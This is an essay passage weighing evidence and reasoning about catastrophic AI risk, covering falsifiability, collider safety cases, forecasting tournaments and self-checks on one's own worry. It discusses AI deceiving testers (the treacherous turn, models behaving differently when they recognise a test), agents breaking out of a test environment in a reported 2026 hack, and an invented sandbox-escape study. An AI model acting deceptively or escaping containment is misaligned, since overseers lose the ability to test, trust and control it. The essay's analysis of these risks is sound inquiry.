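Critics sometimes accuse people of a motte-and-bailey when the modest claim is enough to support their position. A person who wants companies to test their models for dangerous abilities can justify it with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, or just with the risk of cyberattacks. If they say only that AI could be dangerous, they haven't retreated from anything. The modest claim becomes a motte only when they use it to support a policy that would make sense if the chance of catastrophe were 30 per cent, but not if it were 2 per cent.

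A conditional warning can also look like a shift between two claims when it is only one. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker accused the AI researcher Stuart Russell of a "two-step", in which people imagine a dangerous technology with no safeguards and then announce that it must have safeguards. But an engineer who says a bridge will fall unless someone inspects the cables, and then asks for inspections, is being consistent. Pinker and Russell actually disagreed about whether developers would add the safeguards anyway, and Pinker thought nobody would build such a machine without them. His later admission about the recklessness of AI companies weakens that answer.

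It is also unfair to hold one person responsible for another's exaggeration. Shackel's point about doctrines doesn't change this, because one person's claim can protect another's only if they share a doctrine. Christiano and an anonymous poster who thinks everyone will be dead by Christmas may both "worry about AI", but that isn't enough to make a shared doctrine.

Criticizing how a concern is framed can be a way to avoid arguing about it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* holds that the real answer to people who warn of extinction is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". The framing may deserve criticism, including the habit of treating anyone who builds AI as an authority on where it will lead. But "not from AI" is a prediction, so anyone who makes it has to address probabilities rather than dismiss them as the other side's mistake.

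Critics who want to make a fair charge of motte-and-bailey should quote both the bold claim and the modest one, and show that the same person went back to the bold one. They should still examine the evidence for the bold claim, because it may be true even if the person defending it has dodged every question about it.

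## Untested or unfalsifiable: what would count as evidence

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. A fortune-teller who says that a great change will come when the time is right can never be proved wrong, because if nothing happens, the time wasn't right. If an engineer says that a bridge will collapse under a 60-tonne lorry, and nothing that heavy has ever crossed, the claim is untested, but driving one across would settle it. People could also learn a lot without doing that, by checking the engineer's calculations or measuring how far the bridge sags under 40 tonnes.

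The main warning about AI is more like the engineer's. If a company used today's methods to build an AI far more capable than people, and it did no great harm, Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong. One reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028* compared this test to pulling the trigger to see whether a gun is loaded. We need to know whether anything safer can serve as evidence, as the sagging does for the bridge.

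People can also make a testable claim unfalsifiable by the way they defend it. Valentine foresaw that if the events in *AI 2027* didn't happen, someone could argue, perhaps correctly, that the scenario had become famous enough to prevent them. Valentine therefore asked readers to work out beforehand what they would expect to see if the warning had worked, and what they would expect if distress had distorted the forecast. For instance, if the warning had worked, we should be able to find a law or a cancelled project that slowed AI down.

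### Black holes and white dwarfs

Physicists once answered a fear of this kind without waiting to see whether it came true. Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would make microscopic black holes that would settle inside the Earth and consume it. According to standard theory, such black holes would evaporate almost instantly, but critics asked how anyone could be sure.

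The usual answer was that more energetic collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth with collision energies above 100 trillion electronvolts, while the collider can reach 14 trillion. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, the Earth should have disappeared long ago.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, found that the Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions does not by itself show that colliders are safe. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything the collision makes keeps moving very fast and might pass through the Earth. A collider's beams meet head-on, so they might make a black hole slow enough to stay. Electrically charged black holes from either source would stop inside the Earth, but neutral ones might not.

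White dwarfs, which are dead stars so dense that they would stop even a fast neutral black hole, offer a way to test the danger even if the theory that black holes evaporate is wrong. In theories where space has extra dimensions, how fast a black hole would grow depends on how far its unusually strong gravity reaches. If it reaches less than about 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre), the black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to do any damage. If it reaches more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays should have destroyed white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together the arguments cover every possible distance.

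Some white dwarfs can't support this argument because their magnetic fields slow the cosmic rays. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that Giddings and Mangano identified eight white dwarfs with suitable mass, age and magnetic field. Neutron stars, which are even denser, gave helpful but less decisive evidence because their magnetic fields also slow cosmic rays.

This worked because the feared process would have left traces somewhere else, and because well-tested physics connects what happens in a white dwarf to what would happen in the Earth. AI researchers can look for traces in weaker systems, but they have no equally well-tested theory to connect those systems to a superintelligent one. Observing a white dwarf also doesn't change how it behaves, but some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

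### The chance that the argument is wrong

A convincing safety argument can still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they are really giving the chance of a catastrophe if their argument is sound. The full calculation has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

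Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If it does, suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, so the overall chance is about a thousand times the report's figure.

Serious flaws in published papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One of their examples of a flawed model is from Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test. The designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

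They also describe a flaw in the safety case for an earlier American collider. Its analysts had put the risk of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year, partly because the Earth and other bodies had survived so many cosmic rays. But nobody can live on a destroyed planet, so people would find that their own planet had survived even if most hadn't. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the collider hadn't been dangerous despite the flawed argument.

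Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments in sequence, each of which would still give some protection if the one before it failed, but they didn't think the safety report should be the final word. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were even a one in a billion chance that the argument was flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster in that case, the risk would be one in a trillion, which is 10²⁸ times the figure Mangano gave.

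This method's weakness is that nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit this, and their figure of one in a thousand is only an illustration.

Still, the method is a useful check on extreme claims about AI, because doubts about an argument matter most when its conclusion is close to 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose any argument about AI has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if it is. Someone whose argument implies no chance of catastrophe should then estimate 1 per cent, and someone whose argument implies 99 per cent should estimate about 90. Someone who started at 15 per cent would end at 14.5.

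Some people object that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two fears cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. It also compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger without any large statistical trials, and whose managers still had to decide whether to launch.

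### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known accusation that AI warnings are unfalsifiable comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, Mechanize. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay begins by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in whether such warnings are right, but anyone can check their arguments.

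Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will give AI systems preferences very different from ours, and that sufficiently powerful systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues complain that their book supports this argument with parables, including a dialogue between two aliens, and uses almost no research on real models. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

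Barnett and colleagues are especially critical of how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous, or might be planning to poison everybody. Without specific evidence of a plot, we rightly ignore the second possibility.

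The cookie example is less helpful than it looks. If generous colleagues and poisoners are equally likely to bring cookies, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the cookies aren't evidence either way. We eat them anyway because we know from long experience that hardly any colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligent AI. If a chatbot's friendliness is equally uninformative, it shouldn't change the views of either alarmed or calm people.

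Barnett and colleagues also complain both that the theory makes no testable predictions and that it would most naturally predict that we'd catch AI systems plotting to kill people, which we rarely if ever do. These complaints are hard to reconcile, because if the second is right, the theory does make a testable prediction, and the evidence so far counts against it. They could answer that the theory is testable but its defenders reinterpret it after every test. In that case the fault lies with the defenders, and someone else could still state the theory precisely and test it.

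They have a stronger case when they say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easily developers could get language models to behave in a friendly way. A theory that predicted a surprising result deserves more credit than one found to fit it only afterward.

### Arguments made before the data exist

When a reader posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, some commenters objected that it asked for the wrong kind of evidence. One, replying to Barnett and colleagues, argued that dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems were very capable, so people have to rely on logic until then. The commenter reasoned that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI might think of it too, and complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

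An argument about how something is set up can be good before any data arrive. If a school let pupils mark their own exams and gave prizes for high marks, we could predict inflated marks before anyone sat the exam, because we already know a lot about pupils and prizes. The argument about AI needs similar knowledge of what training does, and people can test some of that now.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced humans who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can only change genes, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network, so developers have much finer control. A forum reader replies that developers make all those adjustments with a rule simple enough to fit easily into a strand of DNA, so their control is coarser than it sounds. Researchers can investigate this disagreement by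 predicting what a model will do after a particular kind of training and checking how often the predictions are right.

S.K., who answered the essay point by point on LessWrong, gave another reason not to expect early evidence. S.K. argued that no current model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. On this view, we would see no takeover attempts today whether or not future models will be dangerous.

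If people who are alarmed about a risk have no early evidence for their view, people who expect things to go well have none either. Suppose an alarmed person and a calm person both predict that AI agents will become much more capable by 2030 and will mostly do as they are told. If that happens, it won't favor either person's view over the other's. It would be unfair to call only the alarmed person's view unfalsifiable, since the calm person's view has passed the same tests.

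Some views are more testable than others. Suppose one weather forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that between 10 and 15 millimetres of rain will fall on Saturday. Another says that anything could happen, which amounts to giving that range about 6 per cent. If 12 millimetres fall, the evidence favours the first forecast over the second by 10 to 1. If Saturday is dry, the evidence favours the second. A person whose theory of AI allows for almost any behaviour in the next few years is like the second forecaster, and can't claim much support when one of those behaviours occurs.

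The demand for testable predictions applies most strongly to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. To be 99 per cent sure how something will end, a person usually needs to understand in detail how it works, and that understanding should also yield some unusual predictions about what happens along the way. There are exceptions, such as predicting that a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. But that confidence comes from the many games beginners have already lost to grandmasters, and there is no comparable record for superintelligent AI.

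### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described what he called a treacherous turn. A hostile AI might behave well while it was weak so that people would trust and release it, then turn on them only once they could no longer stop it. Testing the AI beforehand wouldn't help, since a hostile AI would pass.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the philosopher John Danaher compared this to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Many philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, and that some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, looks pointless. Sceptical theists reply that God understands far more than we do, so we can't conclude that suffering is pointless just because it looks that way. Danaher argued that, on Bostrom's view, we similarly can't conclude that an AI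 is safe just because it looks safe.

Critics of sceptical theism say that it proves too much, because if any suffering might serve some greater good, we couldn't know whether to rescue an injured child. Danaher saw a similar problem with Bostrom's claim that an AI could hide its intelligence, since a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already have been doing so.

Danaher thought one could conclude that the idea is absurd, because accepting it would mean giving up the kind of testing that has served engineers well. Or one could conclude that Bostrom was right but hadn't gone far enough, in which case people should stop all AI research at once. Danaher didn't choose between these conclusions, and stressed that there could easily be legitimate concerns about AI even if the criticism is right.

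We can avoid the choice by treating deception as a matter of degree. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is unsafe. An unsafe model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests that it takes for real situations, and never in tests that it recognises. A safe model never misbehaves. Now suppose the model passes 50 tests. The result depends on how many tests an unsafe model would recognise:

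| Share of tests an unsafe model would recognise | Chance that it passes all 50 | Chance that the model is unsafe after passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 61% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

Good behaviour is worthless as evidence only in the last row. Researchers can try to find out which row they are in, for example by measuring how often models recognise tests, and they can design tests that are harder to recognise. Theologians have no comparable way to find out whether suffering is pointless. Bostrom would answer that a clever enough AI could also fool the researchers taking these measurements. That might be true of a superintelligent AI, but it is a poor reason to ignore measurements of today's models.

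If seeing a model misbehave in a test would make you more worried, seeing it behave well must make you less worried, though not necessarily by the same amount. In the middle row, one failure would prove that the model was unsafe, while 50 passes lower the chance that it is unsafe only from 20 to 13 per cent. But it is a mistake to count every failure as evidence of danger and every pass as no evidence, or to be reassured by each pass and blame each failure on a badly designed test.

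### Reconsidering in January 2028

Valentine proposed a review in January 2028 to test whether alarm about AI was justified. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the date was too early. Most people he knew who expected advanced AI fairly soon thought the decisive years would come in the 2030s, so he estimated that a quiet 2028 would be consistent with about 80 per cent of registered forecasts. By mid-2025, even an *AI 2027* co-author put the chance of advanced AI by the end of 2028, nearly a year after Valentine's date, at only 50 per cent.

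A quiet 2028 would prove little, just as three years without a catastrophe would. Suppose you are evenly split between two views. One gives a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI will have arrived by January 2028, and the other gives 2 per cent. If it hasn't arrived, the first view had given that outcome a probability of 0.80 and the second 0.98:

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.98) = 0.45

Your confidence in the first view should therefore fall from 50 to about 45 per cent. If advanced AI had arrived, it should have risen to 91 per cent. A later date would be a better test. If the probability of arrival by the end of 2037 were 80 per cent on the first view and 10 per cent on the second, non-arrival by then would lower your confidence in the first view from 50 to 18 per cent.

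Valentine had thought that people were making predictions that would soon prove right or wrong. Valentine accepted the objection but still hoped to find earlier tests, saying that if alarm really did come from distress, waiting ten years would mean a lot of pointless suffering. One reader suggested a review in 2032 or 2034, expecting growth in computing power to slow substantially by about 2030.

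Some readers did name earlier observations that would change their minds. One thought there was an 80 per cent chance that current methods would lead to superintelligence, and said this would fall to about 70 per cent if no AI had produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.58, so this is a stronger test than the one in the calculation above. AI systems have since produced groundbreaking work in mathematics, so the reader has no reason to lower the figure.

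Another reader believed that a single breakthrough would close at least half the remaining distance to human-level AI, but wouldn't say what it was, in case someone built it. This reader had privately written down specific predictions, and called 2028 a terrible year for reconsidering because "AI doom" and "AI fizzle" implied much the same events until then. Valentine couldn't tell whether this was an honest report of a good theory or a frightening idea that spread because it was frightening. Someone else sensibly asked the reader to at least name a date by which the prediction would have failed, which would not have revealed the breakthrough.

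The date also tests only part of what people fear. As one reader pointed out, if little has changed by 2028, that is evidence that advanced AI will take longer, but almost no evidence of how dangerous it will be. This reader would have been more reassured if progress had started to need even more computing power than expected, or if new methods had come more slowly even though AI was writing much of the code. Either would suggest that AI will improve gradually enough for people to adapt.

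### What forecasters got right and wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most thorough attempts to find out whether evidence can settle the dispute. Between June and October 2022, it ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. They worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree, but the groups still disagreed. Longterm Wiki gives the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' as 0.38 per cent.

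In a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most, such as whether AI systems could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, but the two groups' views still did not converge.

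To move a sceptic from 0.12 to 20 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. That would take nearly eight independent observations, each twice as likely if a catastrophe was coming. One such observation would move the sceptic to 0.24 per cent and the worried person from 20 to 33 per cent. Both would have responded correctly, but they would be further apart in percentage points than before.

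The disagreement is also partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, a forecast that nobody alive today will be able to check.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Language models scored much higher than expected on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average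 probability of 9.7 per cent, while experts had given them 24.6 per cent.

It is tempting to conclude that the people who were more worried have been proved right. They were more nearly right about the speed of progress, but their higher estimates of extinction also depended on what they thought powerful AI would do. Suppose a sceptic reached 0.12 per cent by giving powerful AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and giving catastrophe a 1.2 per cent chance if it did:

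0.10 × 0.012 = 0.0012

If fast progress then convinced the sceptic that powerful AI was certain to arrive, the estimate would rise tenfold, to 1.2 per cent, which is still far below 20. Raising it further would take evidence about the second number. Fast progress might raise that number too, by leaving less time to fix problems, but that would need a separate argument.

Forecasts are also only as useful as the questions behind them. In 2025, the institute published results from a new panel of experts, who had considered several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), critics pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality, and the institute corrected its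 wording. An expert could be certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and also certain that it wouldn't happen.

### What the evidence of 2026 bears on

Eight months before the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the most plausible future risks were those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating for high scores. The hack was the kind of early evidence they had asked for. By their standard, the risk of agents breaking out of a test environment and attacking another company now belongs among the most plausible. The hack also weakens, but doesn't refute, their claim that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them.

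The hack is poor evidence about whether AI systems have alien goals, because an agent that breaks rules to finish a task could have either alien or human-like ones. Overeager employees break rules for the same reason, and Barnett and colleagues thought the bad behaviour listed by Yudkowsky and Soares resembled human misbehaviour. But whether the goals are alien may matter less than both sides suppose, since, as one person in the forum discussion observed, a human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness could also be a disaster.

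Some models recognise tests and change their behaviour, and this finding makes Bostrom's treacherous turn less far-fetched than it looked when Danaher wrote about it. It doesn't show that any model has hidden a plan to take over, because a model might behave differently in a test for a harmless reason, such as having learned what testers like to see.

None of this shows whether much more capable agents would try to take control, or whether they would succeed. Researchers could learn something about the first question by putting successive generations of agents in sandboxes with a way out, in tests disguised well enough that the agents rarely recognise them. People should become less alarmed if more capable agents used the way out less often, and more alarmed if they used it more often. S.K.'s objection would still apply to agents too weak to gain anything by taking over, so even a long run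 of good results would leave some doubt about the first agent strong enough to succeed.

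## Checks on one's own concern

Few people can run experiments on whether AI agents escape a sandbox, but anyone can examine how they reached their own view of the danger. Five checks can help. They start with feelings, which can distort the later checks, and then cover claims, evidence and predictions. Nobody appears to have tried the whole set on people who worry about AI or on people who don't. Experiments on other topics give some support to four of the checks, and the other rests on argument alone.

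Two invented people, Nadia and Tom, will try these checks. Nadia reads about AI most nights and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI systems will permanently take control from people by 2040. Tom sells AI software to schools and thinks the idea is silly. When a friend presses him for a number, he says 0.1 per cent.

### Trace the feeling to its source

One way to check a strong worry about AI is to write down what else has happened in the past day or two and ask whether you would feel the same if the news about AI had been dull. Once any other possible cause has passed, you can ask yourself whether AI still worries you. This should catch incidental emotion, such as dread left over from a bad night.

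Yip and Côté (2013), in *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, tested whether knowing the source of anxiety stops it from affecting decisions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research on Emotion From Psychological Science*, they measured how well people understood emotions, then made some of them anxious by telling them they would have to give a speech on video, while others prepared a grocery list. Among the anxious people, those who understood emotions less well took fewer risks in an unrelated task. In a second experiment, about signing up for a flu clinic, this difference disappeared when the researchers told people where their anxiety came from. Innovations Report's *Higher Emotional Intelligence leads to better decision-making* quotes Côté's advice to put off a decision while you are anxious about something unrelated.

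Later evidence is more mixed. *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (Masters et al., 2025) found carryover effects only in men, and its results cast doubt on some of the previously claimed links between particular incidental emotions and risk taking. *The roles of ability emotional intelligence in predicting affective decision-making* (Sambol, Suleyman and Ball) found that people who understood emotions better tended to make better strategic choices in one emotionally charged task, but that emotional intelligence had no significant link with performance on another test of risk taking. These studies also measured what people chose, not how likely they thought a danger was.

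The check can fail if someone attributes a feeling to the wrong source. In Schwarz and Clore's experiment, students discounted their sadness once they could blame the room, although the room hadn't caused it. Someone with good reason to be alarmed by a report could likewise dismiss the alarm by blaming poor sleep. Waiting helps because alarm caused by tiredness should ease after a good night's sleep. If the anxiety comes from thinking about the matter, it may be worth taking seriously. Côté told the Rotman School of Management that such anxiety can be a sign that you need to be careful.

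For a month, Nadia keeps a diary of her estimates of a risk from AI. For the first two weeks, her father is waiting for medical test results, and she keeps writing 40 per cent. The results come back clear, and over the next two weeks she writes about 25 per cent, though nothing much has happened in AI. So about 15 percentage points of her earlier estimate seem to have come from worry about her father.

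Tom has no feelings about AI to trace. He rereads an account of the Hugging Face hack and is as calm as he was before he first heard about it. Since his calm doesn't change with the news, it isn't evidence that the news is harmless.

### When a danger is accepted but not felt

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had Tom's problem while working on AI risk. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls that he first heard of the danger in 2013 and soon found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but couldn't picture the danger. Nuclear war made him think of charred cities, whereas AI risk made him think of nano-bots, which he wasn't good at imagining. Many of the people he met in the field had the same trouble.

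Carlsmith used to think this was a warning that the argument might be wrong, since gut feelings can be wiser than reasoning. He still thinks they can be, but has come to trust his own less on this subject. He compares his situation to that of young men who sign up for a war. If asked, they might have said they expected the trenches to be horrible and some of their friends to die. They believed this but didn't feel it while surrounded by flags and smiling relatives.

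He also noticed a mistake in his gut reaction to AI. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was shocked when he tried one of the new ones. If a person is shocked by something they had confidently predicted, their feelings didn't reflect their knowledge.

This suggests a test for calm people. Imagine meeting the AI systems you already expect to exist, and ask how worried you would be then. Carlsmith's example, from before GPT-6 existed, is a person who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of doom at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10. Their estimate today should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

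0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But in advance, the same person might guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise their estimate to only 20 per cent. Their estimate today would then be 18 per cent, and they would later get a fright that they could have foreseen.

A more frightened future self might be wrong, so it isn't always right to raise one's estimate of a risk now to match theirs. Carlsmith's exception is someone with a phobia of flying, who knows they will think a crash much more likely once on board but shouldn't raise their estimate now. He calls whether to trust one's future self a judgement call, and tends to trust his own because that self will know more. That seems sensible. A nervous flyer learns nothing about the engines by boarding, but someone who has worked beside very capable AI systems for a year may have learned a lot about how they behave. Carlsmith adds that the views of a less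 frightened future self should count too.

Tom already expects AI to outdo most of his colleagues before he retires. When he pictures such systems running his company, with nobody left who fully understands what they are doing, he feels much more uneasy than he would about a 0.1 per cent risk.

### Write the concern as separate claims

The next step is to list, as separate claims, what would have to happen for the fear to come true, and to give each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The product of these probabilities can then be compared with the overall probability you have been stating. This shows when you have been giving a strong claim the confidence that only a weaker one supports, and when your numbers contradict each other.

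Carlsmith found a contradiction of this kind in his own work. In 2021 he published a report that put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65 per cent. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe if those systems were built, which implies about a 92 per cent chance that things would be all right. He realised that he wouldn't feel nearly so safe if they were built, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

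Here are the first attempts by Nadia and Tom:

| Claim | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040, AI systems outdo skilled people at nearly all work | 90% | 80% |
| If so, some of them try to take control | 40% | 10% |
| If they try, they succeed and people never regain control | 60% | 25% |
| All three | 22% | 2% |

Nadia's 22 per cent is close to what she wrote in her diary after her father's good news, and far below the 40 per cent she had been telling people. Tom's mistake is proportionally bigger. His three figures imply a risk of 2 per cent, which is 20 times the 0.1 per cent he gave his friend. To keep the 0.1 per cent, he would have to believe that the chance of a takeover would be only 1 in 800 if AI did outdo people at nearly everything, and he doesn't believe that.

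The evidence for splitting up a forecast as a check on one's own concern is indirect. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, gave some forecasters a lesson on building scenarios. It covered decision trees, which split a forecast into branches, and warned against giving competing outcomes probabilities that total more than 100 per cent. These forecasters became more accurate than people who had no training. But the lesson contained other advice too, so splitting up the forecast may not be what improved their accuracy.

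The numbers can also be almost arbitrary. Carlsmith imagines a person who is asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰, which is ten billion times higher, though they have learned nothing new. Tom's 0.1 per cent was somewhat arbitrary too, since he had picked it to mean "no". A person who can't say why a figure is 40 rather than 20 should try both and see how much the total changes. They should also ask whether the feared outcome could happen in a way they haven't listed.

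### Ask whether the same evidence would count for the other side

Julia Galef, who wrote *The Scout Mindset*, recommends what she calls the selective sceptic test. *The scientist mode, the scout mindset and flashcards* describes it as imagining that the evidence favoured your opponents and asking how far you would then trust it. The test targets the habit of searching an unwelcome study for flaws while accepting a welcome one without checking it.

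In the classic experiment on this, *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) recruited people with strong views for or against the death penalty and showed them research on whether it deters murder. In an earlier study with this method, people had rated the research that agreed with them more highly, and their views had become more extreme whichever research they read. This time, the researchers told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

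Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, reports that the participants asked to be fair were just as biased as people in the earlier study. Those who imagined the opposite result showed no such bias and didn't become more extreme. So sincerely trying to be objective doesn't guarantee that a person is. Lord and colleagues found the same advantage for considering the opposite in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The two experiments together had only 150 participants, which is few for such a famous result.

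The problem may also be smaller than the early work suggested. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that people only occasionally move from a moderate view to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence.

Nadia and Tom try the test on an invented study. Researchers gave an AI agent a dull task in a sandbox with a hidden way out, and the agent escaped in 12 of 100 runs. Nadia thought this was damning, and Tom thought the set-up was contrived. They then imagine the agent had never escaped. Nadia admits she would have called the set-up contrived and said the agent probably knew it was being tested. Tom admits he would have sent the study to his customers.

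Both have failed, but one of Nadia's complaints is still valid. The agent might recognise the test, which is a fair reason to treat a pass as weaker evidence than a failure, though not as worthless. Her complaint that the set-up is too artificial to be informative applies whether or not the agent escapes.

The test can also mislead, because an honest reader may trust a study less when its result is surprising, as Ben did with the study of a safety test. It is safest to apply the test to the methods first, and then consider how surprising the result is. Otherwise a person might excuse every double standard as prior knowledge or discard real knowledge.

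Nadia decides that she has been reading too much into studies like this one. She lowers her estimate from 40 to 30 per cent for the chance that capable systems would try to take control, which brings her total to 16 per cent. Tom raises his estimate from 10 to 15 per cent, for a total of 3 per cent.

Galef has a related test for conduct. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) illustrates it with a Democrat who heard in 2009 that his party planned to abolish the filibuster, imagined George W. Bush's side using a similar tactic, and realised he would have hated it. Tom could use this test too, because he has always pointed out that AI safety charities need donations but has never mentioned his own commission.

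### Picture life if you were wrong

People may struggle to weigh evidence fairly if they can't bear one of the answers. In a February 2008 post, *Leave a Line of Retreat*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that they first suppose the unwelcome answer is true, without arguing about whether it is, and work out in detail what the world would be like and what they would do. He suggested going back to the evidence only after that.

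Yudkowsky's example is someone who may lose their job. The prospect is most frightening while they refuse to think about it. Once they have worked out how long their savings would last and looked at what other jobs there are, they can better judge how likely the layoffs are. He hopes that imagining a bad outcome takes less courage than estimating its probability, and that imagining it first makes the estimating easier.

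A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Leave a Line of Retreat*, a 2012-era forum repost of the essay, objected that picturing another reality isn't a good argument for anything.

 That is true, but Yudkowsky doesn't offer it as one. The exercise is preparation for looking at the arguments.

Yudkowsky cites no experiments, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Engelmann and colleagues found no significant increase in wishful thinking when they raised the possible loss. If raising the threat has little effect on people's judgment, making a conclusion somewhat easier to bear may also do little to improve it, although people did judge more accurately when a pattern carried no threat at all.

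The exercise can also go wrong because vivid images can lead people to neglect probabilities. Someone who spends an evening picturing a takeover may come away thinking it more likely, though Yudkowsky says that visualising a feared world does no harm if that world isn't real. It is wise to write the probabilities down first, and to change them afterwards only for a reason that would make sense to someone who hadn't done the exercise.

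For Nadia, the unwelcome conclusion is that the danger is small. She would have to tell her sister that three years of warnings were mistaken, and she might have less to talk about with her closest friends, whom she met at a discussion group on AI. Another of Galef's questions is whether she would still hold her view if the others in the group gave it up. She thinks she would, though less loudly. She decides that if the danger were small, she would keep the friends, apologise to her sister and restart the pension payments she stopped last year. Her estimate stays at 16 per cent. This could mean that the fear of losing her friends wasn't affecting it, or that she didn't picture the loss honestly enough to find out.

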